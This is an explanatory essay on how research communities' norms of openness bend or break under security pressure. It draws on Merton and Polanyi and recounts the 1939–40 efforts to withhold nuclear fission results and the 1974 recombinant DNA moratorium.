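# How openness norms in research communities bend or break under security pressure

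## What the openness norm is and what counts as restricting it

The openness norm is the expectation in a research community that members share their results, methods and materials, such as data, samples and software, so that others can check and use them. Scientists normally follow this norm. A researcher who doesn't publish a result usually breaks no law, but colleagues who learn of it may disapprove.

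The norm comes under pressure when a result looks dangerous. Dual-use research produces results that can be used for good or harm, so those who do it have to weigh the value of sharing against the harm a reader might do. Physicists faced this choice over nuclear fission in 1939. Biologists faced it over recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources) in the 1970s and over the H5N1 bird flu virus in 2011, and AI companies face it now over their models and some of their research. The responses range from a short delay to indefinite secrecy, and comparing them requires some idea of what openness does for science.

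### Common ownership and credit

The classic account is *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), in which the American sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that scientists regard as binding. Universalism means judging a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. "Communism", a word Merton used in a non-political sense, means common ownership of findings. Disinterestedness means that the profession's controls keep personal motives in check, whatever those motives are. Organised scepticism means suspending judgement on a claim until its evidence and logic have passed examination. Nobody had written these norms down as a code, so Merton inferred them from what scientists did and wrote, and from their indignation when a colleague broke them.

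Common ownership is the part of Merton's account that matters most for openness. Findings grow out of the work of many people, past and present, so on Merton's account they belong to the community, and the discoverer keeps only recognition. Boyle's law is named after Boyle, for example, but his heirs have no say over who uses it. Colleagues cannot credit a discovery they have never seen, so recognition depends on publication. This gives researchers a reason to share: they give up the result and receive esteem, roughly in proportion to what the result adds to common knowledge. Because credit is the only property a scientist has in a discovery, Merton considered disputes over who was first to be a normal feature of science.

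Merton called secrecy "the antithesis of this norm". His example was Henry Cavendish, the English natural philosopher who did not communicate important discoveries. People admired Cavendish's talent but disapproved of his silence, although he had no ulterior motive. So a good or harmless motive does not by itself excuse withholding. Merton's essay has no separate category for scientists who stay silent to prevent harm, but it cites an older, similar dispute. The French naturalist Réaumur published methods of making steel, and some people objected that he had given away secrets. He answered that men of science owe a duty first to their country, but also to the rest of the world. Researchers still disagree about which duty comes first when a government asks them to keep quiet.

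Organised scepticism depends on common ownership, because experts can examine only what they can see. Merton found no satisfactory evidence that scientists were more honest than other people, and he attributed the apparent rarity of fraud in science to fellow experts' ability to verify results. He also said that this control weakens when scientists deal mainly with lay people who cannot check what they are told. A laboratory that announces a result but withholds the method puts outside experts in much the same position as lay people, at least for that result.

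### Open criticism and the correction of error

Merton described what scientists expect of each other. In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) tried to show why science would not work without openness. He compared scientists to a group of helpers trying to finish a very large jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If each helper takes away a share of the pieces, the group gets almost nowhere, because few of the pieces in any one share fit together. If each gets a complete duplicate set, the group does little better than its best member would alone. The helpers work much faster when they all sit at one puzzle, in sight of each other, because every piece placed shows the rest what they can try next. Published results let scientists follow each other's progress in the same way. Polanyi argued that scientists in complete isolation would soon use up the problems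 they already knew of, and that progress would then stop.

Visibility also lets scientists correct mistakes. Each scientist understands only a small part of science but can judge work in neighboring fields, and these overlapping areas of competence together cover all of science. Authority in science is therefore mutual, and, as Polanyi (1967) put it in *The Growth of Science in Society*, "scientists keep watch over each other".

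If security restrictions limit a result to a ministry or an employer's review board, the people most likely to find an error in it may never see it. The restriction may even be based on such an error, since outsiders cannot check whether the alarming result is correct.

Polanyi accepted that referees should keep out work that looks unsound, and he conceded that scientific opinion is sometimes mistaken and may suppress good, unorthodox work for a time. Such rejections are part of ordinary criticism. A security restriction differs because it can stop a paper that every referee believes is right, and their confidence in it may be the reason for concern. Polanyi also explicitly excluded research in industrial and government laboratories, so his argument fits universities best. It applies to a company's laboratory to the extent that the laboratory depends on outside critics to find its mistakes.

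### Counter-norms and ordinary secrecy

Merton and Polanyi described science at its best, but later research found practice to be more mixed. Ian Mitroff (1974), in *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists*, studied forty-two prestigious scientists who worked on the lunar rocks. *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research* reports that he interviewed each of them four times over three years, between Apollo missions. Nearly all of them laughed at the idea of the dispassionate scientist. They described their colleagues, and often themselves, as advocates who looked for evidence in favour of their own theories. Several defended this, and one argued that bias serves science well because somebody has to argue for each side of the evidence.

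Mitroff concluded that scientists follow a set of counter-norms alongside Merton's norms. The counter-norm to common ownership is "solitariness", which extends a scientist's property rights to include protective control over what happens to a discovery. Mitroff wrote that under this counter-norm, secrecy "becomes a necessary moral act" (quoted in Gilmore, 2023, *Scientific norms and counter-norms*). He thought the tension between the two sets of norms might be necessary for science to work rationally, and he did not treat such secrecy as simple misconduct.

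The study is good evidence that the counter-norms exist but weak evidence of how widespread they are, because it covers a small elite in an unusual field. One interviewee remarked that lunar physics was not typical of science. Haas and Park (2010), in *To Share or Not to Share?*, found similar evidence of withholding in a much larger data set, covering 1,251 geneticists and other life scientists. They argued that scientists who value the norm of sharing may still withhold information because it is often hard to tell what proper conduct requires, and that in such cases scientists look to their professional peers for guidance.

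Openness is no less important if individual scientists are as partisan as Mitroff's interviewees said. Correction then has to come from their rivals, who need to see the work.

### Secrecy for priority and secrecy for security

Most secrecy in everyday science protects priority. A research group keeps quiet about a promising result until the paper is ready, so that nobody else publishes it first. This long-standing practice delays the community's access to the result but doesn't prevent it, because the group gets credit only by publishing.

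Secrecy meant to prevent harm works differently:

- It protects third parties, and the researcher who keeps silent usually pays for it in lost recognition.
- It has no natural end. A recipe for a weapon may be as dangerous in ten years as it is today, so someone has to decide when the silence stops.
- It is hard to aim. Researchers can rarely keep a method from every possible attacker without also keeping it from most of the critics who would test it.

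Keeping a result secret for security reasons also requires forecasting how others will use it, and such forecasts can be badly wrong. Polanyi recalled that when he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme in January 1945 about possible technical uses of the theory of relativity, neither could think of one. Within months the atomic bomb had exploded, which Polanyi regarded as such a use. The opposite mistake, seeing danger where there is little, is just as possible and harder to discover, because no one sees what would have happened if the result had been published.

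Commercial secrecy, which protects income, also restricts openness. Merton saw a plain conflict between common ownership of findings and treating technology as private property, and noted that some scientists, including Einstein, took out patents. Some did so defensively, to make sure the public could use the work.

In practice the motives mix. A company may withhold a method both because it is dangerous and because it is valuable, and outsiders can't tell from the withholding alone which reason applies. It helps to ask what would lead the group to publish. A group that publishes as soon as its claim to be first is safe was protecting priority, while one that would publish once a defence against misuse existed was withholding the work for security.

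### What is restricted, and by whom

Security restrictions differ in what they restrict. The strictest prevent the work itself, so nobody obtains the result. Others allow the work but limit what researchers publish. A third kind allows the paper to be published but withholds the materials, such as a virus sample, a data set or an AI model. A fourth lets people use the materials under conditions but doesn't give them a copy.

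The difference between having a copy and having access is especially clear in AI. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take those copies back. If people can reach a model only through the developer's servers, the developer can refuse a user, monitor use or withdraw the model. Outside researchers can still study how the model behaves, but not everything inside it.

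The main forms of restriction are as follows.

| Form | What happens | What it restricts | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Researchers agree to pause certain experiments | The work | Peers |
| Self-censorship | Researchers withhold their own results, without a legal order | Publication | Authors, alone or with peers |
| Redaction | The paper appears without the details needed to repeat the result | Part of the publication | Authors and journals, sometimes at a state's request |
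| Prepublication review | Someone examines a paper for security risk before it appears | Publication | Peers, an employer or the state |
| Coordinated disclosure | The finder of a security flaw first tells those who can fix it, and the public later | The timing of publication | The finder, with those who can fix the flaw |
| Controlled access | Only vetted people receive withheld details or use a restricted model | Access | Whoever holds the material |
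| Staged release | A developer releases an AI model in steps, by size, by capability or by group of users | Models and access | The employer |

A moratorium on research differs from a pause on publication. Under a moratorium, the dangerous knowledge does not yet exist. When authors hold back a finished paper, at least one laboratory already has that knowledge, and another group may reach it independently.

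It also matters who imposes the restriction. Authors know the work best and can act early, but they can bind only themselves. Peers can threaten an author's reputation, which has little effect on someone who does not care about their opinion. A journal controls only what it publishes, so a determined author can send the paper elsewhere. An employer can enforce silence through a contract, and may have commercial reasons for doing so. The state can impose legal penalties, though generally only within its own borders. A ninety-day delay chosen by an author is therefore a different restriction from one ordered by a ministry, and authors are likely to judge the two differently.

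### Bending and breaking

The openness norm bends when a research community accepts a limited exception for a stated reason but still treats sharing as the default. It breaks when withholding becomes the default and sharing needs a reason. Researchers can therefore restrict a great deal without giving up the norm, or give it up through rules that look mild.

The definitions depend on who has to justify themselves, not on how much stays secret. If a community permanently withholds one narrow class of results, such as the exact steps for making a pathogen more contagious, and shares everything else as before, the norm has bent, even though that class is completely secret. The definitions also concern communities, so one secretive researcher cannot break the norm alone. If colleagues object to the secrecy, the researcher has violated the norm, but the norm has neither bent nor broken. Merton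 made a similar point about scientists who showed national bias in wartime, arguing that a community reaffirms a norm when it condemns a violation.

In a hypothetical case, a researcher finds a flaw in the software of a hospital pump. She tells the manufacturer, and she and the journal agree to hold the paper for ninety days so that the manufacturer can repair the pumps. The full paper, including the method, appears on the ninety-first day. The norm has bent rather than broken, because the exception covers one paper, has a reason that anyone can assess, and ends on a fixed date.

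Small changes to the facts alter the answer. If she had asked for the ninety days to finish a second paper before a rival group did, the same delay would be ordinary priority secrecy, not a security restriction. If the manufacturer kept asking for another ninety days and the journal agreed each time without asking why, silence would have become the default for this paper. The norm would have broken in that field if journals came to handle all such flaws this way, so that authors had to argue for a publication date.

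The other case is a laboratory where every paper needs permission before it can be published. Whether this bends or breaks the openness norm depends on who has to justify their choice. If a committee has two weeks to object, must give its reasons in writing, and loses the right to object if it misses the deadline, then whoever wants to withhold a paper has to justify doing so, and the norm has only bent. If the committee has no deadline, owes no explanation, and expects authors to show why publication would benefit the laboratory, the norm has broken within that laboratory, because sharing now requires a justification.

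The committee's written rules and its treatment of doubtful cases are better evidence of whether it restricts openness than the share of papers it approves. The most useful cases are papers that nobody can say are dangerous or safe. The committee could approve 95% of papers and still make every author argue for release. The approval rate also leaves out papers that researchers never submitted because they expected a refusal.

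The openness norm can break inside one laboratory without breaking across the whole field. Other researchers may keep publishing, treat the laboratory as an outlier and give little weight to claims they cannot check. But if most of the leading work moves into laboratories with similar rules, researchers elsewhere may still believe in openness but can no longer check much of the work that matters most to their field.

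## Withholding results by agreement: nuclear fission, 1939 to 1940

In 1939 and 1940 physicists in the United States tried to keep results about nuclear fission out of print, though no law or government order required them to. Their first plan needed the agreement of laboratories in four countries and collapsed in April 1939, after about three weeks. A narrower plan, which worked through the editors of American journals, took hold in June 1940 and was still nominally in force in 1945. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart reconstructed both plans from private papers and interviews.

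### Szilard's early proposal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to England from Nazi persecution, began thinking in 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction. Neutrons are uncharged particles in atomic nuclei. If a neutron hit a nucleus and knocked out two more, and each of those did the same, the reactions would double in number at every step and release an enormous amount of energy. Szilard didn't know of any element that behaved this way, but he patented the idea. He persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, warning of a small but real chance of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones.

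In 1935 Szilard proposed a secrecy agreement to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford. Under it, physicists would share results in the dangerous area only with nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Szilard expected most people to think any action premature until it was too late.

Leading British physicists were cool towards Szilard. They thought his chain reaction unworkable, suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent, and found scientific secrecy alien. None of the mechanisms he was considering would in fact have worked. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Katja Grace in 2014 (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*) that people at the time saw Szilard, perhaps accurately, as "kind of a crank". Wellerstein thought that Szilard used the patent mainly to get the British authorities interested, and that it achieved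 little. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled writing to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. He sent that letter on 21 December 1938 and cancelled it by telegram five weeks later, after hearing about fission.

### Fission and the letter to Joliot

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin had found that a uranium nucleus can split in two when a neutron hits it. To judge whether a chain reaction was possible, physicists next needed to know how many new neutrons each split releases. Some neutrons escape from the uranium, and other nuclei absorb some without splitting. If each fission releases two neutrons, more than half of them must cause another fission for the reaction to grow, but if each releases three and a half, fewer than a third need to. The average number of neutrons per fission was therefore especially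 sensitive information in early 1939, and only a few laboratories could measure it.

Szilard had moved to New York, where he tried to persuade Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the subject quiet. Fermi's answer, relayed by their colleague Isidor Rabi, was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard later wrote that both he and Fermi wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming a chain reaction would happen and taking precautions.

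On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose group he expected to be working on the same question. He explained that a chain reaction might lead to bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general", and particularly in the hands of certain governments. Physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publication and to ask colleagues in England and France to do the same. Szilard told Joliot that they had reached no definite conclusions, and that he was writing only to explain a cable he might send some weeks later.

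The letter contained no definite request and had little effect. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but he did not refer to secrecy. The French therefore had good reason to expect Fermi to publish if they waited. Weeks passed without a cable, and Joliot's colleague Lew Kowarski later recalled that they assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. "We simply published," he said. Their note in the British journal *Nature* in mid-March reported that fission releases neutrons but not how many.

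### The Columbia papers and the Weisskopf telegram

By then physicists at Columbia had the same result. Szilard had borrowed $2,000 from a friend to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn observed the neutrons. Fermi's group confirmed them with a different experiment. The Columbia physicists estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. On 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, they sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal.

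Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, met Fermi in Washington and argued for withholding the papers. Fermi regarded publication as basic to scientific morality. After a long discussion he still thought the restriction was wrong, but he said that this was a democracy and that he would abide by the majority's wish. He then arranged for the journal to delay the papers indefinitely.

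The news of the French note undid this agreement almost at once. Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He also argued that Joliot would have to agree to secrecy if Columbia stayed silent, because the Americans would know the French results and the French would not know theirs. But a group that publishes alone gets the credit, so Columbia's silence could just as easily have encouraged the French to keep publishing. Fermi and Szilard left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, who took some weeks to make it.

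Szilard's friends tried to arrange the agreement without Pegram while he deliberated. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, cabled Hans Halban, a close friend who worked with Joliot. He reported that American authors had delayed their papers and asked whether Joliot would do the same. Under the proposal, physicists would send papers to journals as usual, but the journals would not print them until it was certain they could do no harm. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

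The plan gained support quickly:

- In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised their support, and they expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate.
- Niels Bohr, who was visiting the United States from Copenhagen, doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep important results from military experts. He went along anyway and drafted a letter asking his institute in Denmark to clear any publication with him first, though he apparently did not post it at once.
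- Richard Roberts and his colleagues at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, who had also observed neutrons from uranium, promised to withhold future papers.
- John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, joined too. Nearly every important American physics paper passed through his office, so he could put other fission researchers in touch with the group.

Some of these supporters had doubts. Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian member of the group, warned the British physicist Paul Dirac that Americans realised their interests might suffer if they stayed silent while others published. The agreement depended on everyone joining, and the French had not joined.

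### Why the French group published

The French cabled on about 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable" but had come too late. They had learned that Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press on 24 February about Roberts's work. Szilard replied that Roberts had found only delayed neutrons, a harmless side effect that appears some seconds after fission, and asked them again to accept the proposal. Joliot answered that he had studied the question and favored publishing now.

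Weart collected the group's reasons from later recollections and from the documents. The table sets them beside what is now known.

| Reason | What the French group believed | What was in fact the case |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Scientists belong to an international fellowship, and secrecy is alien to it | This was a conviction of Joliot's, which no assurance about the plan could change |
| Fear of being scooped | Laboratories everywhere were working on the problem and would publish first | Only Columbia was doing a similar experiment, and it was holding its papers |
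| Doubt that others would comply | Not everyone would keep an unprecedented pact, promoted as far as they knew by two refugees on the fringe of Columbia | Leading physicists in Britain and America had agreed, but neither Fermi nor Bohr had written to Paris to say so |
| Funding | They would struggle to pay for research on industrial nuclear power if others published first | Nobody found out, because the group did publish |
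| Doubt that a bomb was near | A bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and power reactors would come sooner | They were right about a bomb made from tons of natural uranium, but nobody had yet seriously considered the materials that later worked |
| Leaks | Privately circulated papers would reach Germany and the Soviet Union, where physicists already knew that fission mattered | German scientists were indeed discussing uses of fission openly by June |
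| Press reports | Americans had already announced the main result | A Science Service release of 16 March wrongly described the French finding as confirming Roberts's |

Joliot gave Szilard a shorter explanation at the time, in a letter of 19 April. He wrote that other groups were also working on the question, and that scientific papers and newspapers were already explaining how fission could release energy. He said these were the only reasons for his cable. He also said he supported an agreement in principle, provided that it covered every laboratory able to do the work.

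The letter is better evidence than memories recorded decades later, but Joliot was writing to a competitor and had little reason to tell Szilard that he feared losing the race or his funding. The two accounts are compatible, and in both he doubted that an incomplete agreement could keep the secret. Henry Smyth gave a third version in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the American government's official history of the bomb project. He wrote that Joliot apparently refused because the *Physical Review* had printed a letter sent in before all the Americans had joined. That may be a garbled reference to Roberts's work.

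Pegram then decided that secrecy was hopeless. Szilard later learned that a misunderstanding had contributed to the decision. Rabi had visited the University of Illinois, found that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist there, knew about the Columbia results, and concluded that the secret was out. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber in confidence. The Columbia papers appeared on 15 April.

### What the April paper set off

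On 7 April Joliot, Halban and Kowarski sent *Nature* an estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission, the result Szilard had most wanted to withhold. *Nature* published it on 22 April. Their estimate was about 3.5, but the true value is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it is.

Scientists in Germany reacted within days, according to *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986). Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education after his Göttingen colleague Wilhelm Hanle gave a talk on a uranium "burner". The ministry arranged a conference, which met on 29 April and decided to secure all the uranium in the country. Abraham Esau, who led the conference, also banned the export of uranium compounds. Separately, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office on 24 April about the possibility of an explosive. When war broke out, Germany was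 the only power with a military office devoted solely to the uses of fission.

In Britain the same paper led George Thomson of Imperial College to warn the government. On 26 April a minister asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain as much Belgian uranium as they could. The evidence that the paper had an effect in the Soviet Union is weaker. Badash and colleagues repeat a report that the physicist Igor Tamm told students the discovery meant someone could build a bomb able to destroy a city. Weart said only that the paper "may" have helped start Soviet nuclear research.

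Weart concluded that Szilard's effort had "failed disastrously". It did not stop publication, and the paper plainly prompted official programmes in Germany and Britain. How much difference silence would have made is less clear. German physicists could have measured the neutrons themselves, though perhaps not for some months. In June Siegfried Flügge, who worked at a Berlin research institute, published a review of fission research worldwide and calculated that a large enough mass of uranium would explode violently. An early start did not decide the outcome either. Germany never built a bomb, and British research was close to ending by early 1940. It revived when Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions most readily, would be enough for a bomb.

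In July 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, and that it might still be possible to stop certain types of publication later, as "a sort of second line of defense".

### How American physicists came to agree in 1940

After the war began in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain soon stopped publishing on fission. In the neutral United States, publication continued almost unhindered. President Roosevelt had appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, but it did nothing about secrecy. When Szilard raised the matter on 27 April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists might censor themselves.

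Szilard had started with a paper of his own, in which he calculated that a reactor of uranium and graphite would probably work. He sent it to the *Physical Review* in February and asked Tate to delay printing it. He also used the paper as leverage. As he recalled, he told Albert Einstein that he would publish it unless the government asked him not to and took some action, and Einstein passed on the warning in a letter meant for the White House. In late April Szilard persuaded Herbert Anderson, one of Fermi's graduate students, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

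The next result at issue was Fermi and Anderson's measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. When Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, Fermi "really lost his temper". But Pegram, who had allowed publication the year before, then asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi complied. Neither Szilard nor Weart explains exactly why Pegram changed his mind. By then the war had been going on for months, and the measurement was obviously useful for building a reactor.

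In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper he was about to publish. Turner had worked out that uranium-238, the common form of uranium, would turn into a new element inside a reactor, and that this element should also undergo fission. The element, later named plutonium, offered the easiest route to a bomb, although Turner did not realise this. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, which implied an official scheme that did not exist. Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay his paper.

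This was partly luck. Turner had thought to ask, but Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley saw no connection between their research and fission. In the *Physical Review* of 15 June they reported making neptunium from uranium, the first step in the process Turner had described. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Approaching authors one at a time worked only with people who already suspected their results were dangerous. A reviewer who knew the whole field might have recognised the problem.

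Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin supplied a system of review. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences and was a member of a division of its National Research Council, where he proposed controlling publication. Smyth dates the proposal to April 1940, and Weart to around the beginning of June. If Smyth is right, the June protest did not prompt the proposal, though it may have helped persuade others to accept it. The council set up a general committee on publications under Luther Eisenhart, and Breit chaired its subcommittee on uranium.

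When an editor had doubts about a paper, he sent a copy to Breit, directly or through Eisenhart. Breit posted it to the members of his subcommittee, including Pegram, Wigner, Briggs and the chemist Harold Urey, and then told the editor what they had decided. The members let harmless papers through and held back the others. Breit had no legal power to enforce this peer review. According to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*, 237 journals across every field related to defence were cooperating within a year.

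The war explains much of this success. Breit was writing to editors while German troops pursued the remains of the French army. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis".

The scheme's design also helped. Szilard had needed laboratories in four countries to agree, and one refusal broke up his coalition. Breit needed only American editors to agree, because the belligerent countries had already stopped publishing fission research. He also wrote as chairman of a national scientific body's committee, whereas in 1939 the French had known of Szilard's plan mainly through two refugees.

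Complying also became easier over time. Smyth noted that most American physicists soon moved into war work, which left the committee with almost no papers to review. The fact that the system ran smoothly in later years is therefore weak evidence that physicists would have kept accepting refusals in peacetime.

The openness norm bent in American physics as a whole but broke in fission research. Across physics, doubtful papers went to reviewers for a stated reason and ordinary work still appeared, while Weart describes the censorship of fission research as total within a few weeks. Government secrecy then gradually replaced the physicists' own arrangement. Wellerstein told Grace that control passed from individuals to journals, then to civilian officials, and finally to the army by 1943. The people who set up the early controls thought these controls were temporary, and even military planners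 expected most of the secrecy to end soon after the war, but secrecy about the bomb became permanent.

### Credit and compensation

Szilard and Breit between them proposed four measures to limit the credit that authors lost by withholding results, and to keep research going among people the organisers trusted.

Physicists would still send their papers to a journal, which would record the date it received them. If somebody else later published the same result, the physicists could use that date to prove they had it first. Weisskopf's telegram included this idea, and the Columbia groups had already used it in March 1939.

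Cooperating laboratories would circulate manuscripts privately and read each other's work, as Szilard had suggested in 1935. This early form of controlled access preserved some of the criticism that publication makes possible, but only from a small group of readers.

Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

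Szilard wrote to Briggs that a young physicist who had not yet made a name should not have to withhold results without compensation. He suggested adding to these physicists' salaries, perhaps from a special fund. Weart thought Szilard was answering objections from younger men at Columbia. The uranium committee remained almost inactive, and nothing suggests that it ever created the fund.

At least some of the withheld work was later published, as promised. APS News (2024) reports from Tate's correspondence that on 5 March 1946 he sent off a group of articles and letters that their authors had voluntarily withheld during the war. One withheld letter, *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* (Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues, 1946), announced the discovery of plutonium and appeared with a note that the journal had received it on 28 January 1941. Glenn Seaborg and Edwin McMillan shared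 the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on elements of this kind, so the five-year delay did not keep them from being recognized. But both men had been working on one of the most famous projects in history. The delay would have been much harder on a graduate student with a withheld thesis and no job, which was the problem Szilard's fund was meant to solve.

### The carbon measurement

The strongest claim for the value of this secrecy concerns Fermi and Anderson's measurement of neutron absorption in carbon. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they cause fission more readily. Graphite, a form of carbon, is cheap and plentiful, but it works only if it absorbs almost no neutrons. Fermi and Anderson found that it absorbs very few.

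German scientists made their own measurement later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen found in heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Weart argued that publishing the American figure "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

The dates fit this argument. Fermi and Anderson had their result in the spring of 1940, and Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen wrote up the German measurement in January 1941. A published American figure would have given Bothe and Jensen a strong reason to check their graphite for impurities, so withholding it may have kept them from correcting their error.

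Later research on the German project weakens the claim. The historian Mark Walker has argued that German army scientists learned in 1941 that impurities had distorted the result. On his account, they kept to heavy water because they thought making graphite pure enough would cost too much. If so, they would have learned little from the American paper that they did not soon find out for themselves, although they would have learned it before committing to heavy water. Even with a working reactor, Germany would have been a long way from a bomb, because it would still have had to extract plutonium and design a weapon. Withholding the figure probably did some good, but the evidence does not show that it was decisive.

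The secrecy also hurt the Allies. Members of the French team escaped to England in 1940 still committed to deuterium, and British researchers followed them in regarding carbon as an unlikely choice. Weart thought the Columbia measurement could have changed their course too. Private circulation was supposed to prevent such losses among friendly laboratories.

### The silence in the journals

Withholding papers can itself reveal secret research. According to a well-known account, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched foreign journals early in 1942 for responses to his own work on fission. He found that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on the subject, concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin in April to urge a Soviet programme.

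The gap was easy to see. Scientists around the world had published almost a hundred articles on fission by October 1939, but American papers on it almost ceased after June 1940. During the war, TIME reported that the National Academy of Sciences had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications and that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice. In 1942 TIME's *Science Hush-Hushed* reported 50 papers at an American Physical Society meeting that usually heard 150 or more.

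A reader could infer from thin journals alone only that American physicists were busy with war work, which might have been radar or explosives. The disappearance of fission, a very active subject, was more revealing, and a specialist like Flerov was well placed to notice it. His inference is believable, but its influence is easy to exaggerate. Soviet intelligence had been receiving reports on British bomb research since autumn 1941, so Stalin's government did not depend on a physicist's reading of the journals to learn that its allies were interested in a bomb.

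## Pausing experiments instead of papers: recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1976

In July 1974, eleven American molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA. They published the request, described the experiments that worried them and did not ask anyone to withhold papers, so the journals had no gap like the one the physicists left in 1940, which Flerov noticed. The pause lasted seven months, until scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules.

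### What the biologists feared

By late 1972 biologists had a simple way to make recombinant DNA. The enzyme EcoRI, from Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends. Two pieces cut this way cling to each other, whatever species they came from, and a second enzyme seals the join. Researchers can use these enzymes to insert a gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria, and then put the plasmid into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Each time the bacteria divide, they copy the foreign gene along with their own.

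The first alarm came in 1971, before the method was this easy. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to copy the virus's genes in *E. coli*. When she described the plan on a summer course, her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Pollack complained that Berg was using "a bug that grows in your gut". Berg consulted colleagues and put off that part of the work. According to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Mertz later made the hybrid molecules by the EcoRI method but destroyed them in a steriliser without ever putting them into bacteria.

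Biologists mainly feared an accident. A harmless laboratory strain might acquire a gene for a toxin, for antibiotic resistance or for cancer, infect a technician and then spread. Nobody knew how likely this was. At an earlier Asilomar meeting in January 1973, about 100 scientists reviewed the evidence on tumour viruses and found no proof that any of them caused cancer in people. One participant suggested that five or ten deaths might be a small sacrifice for progress against cancer. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, refused to accept this, because the people who died might have no connection with the research.

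### From the Gordon Conference to the Berg letter

In June 1973 Boyer spoke at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual meeting in New Hampshire. He and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics, and *E. coli* had copied the combined plasmid. Cohen had wanted to keep this quiet until they published, which was an ordinary way to protect priority. After Boyer's talk someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. The next morning, after about half an hour, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem. They also voted to publish their request, which appeared in *Science* that September.

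The academy turned to Berg. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of the scientists asking for plasmids were by then planning the same kind of tumour virus experiment he had given up, and Berg recalled being "really shocked". He met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974. They decided to ask for a moratorium, and four more scientists, including Boyer and Cohen, later signed the appeal.

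In this appeal, usually called the Berg letter, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- Type 1 was the construction of new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those strains did not already have. It also covered new combinations of resistance to useful antibiotics, unless they already existed in nature.
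- Type 2 was the joining of DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The signatories asked colleagues to weigh carefully any plans to join ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, but did not ask them to stop such work. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that colleagues might have to abandon some worthwhile work.

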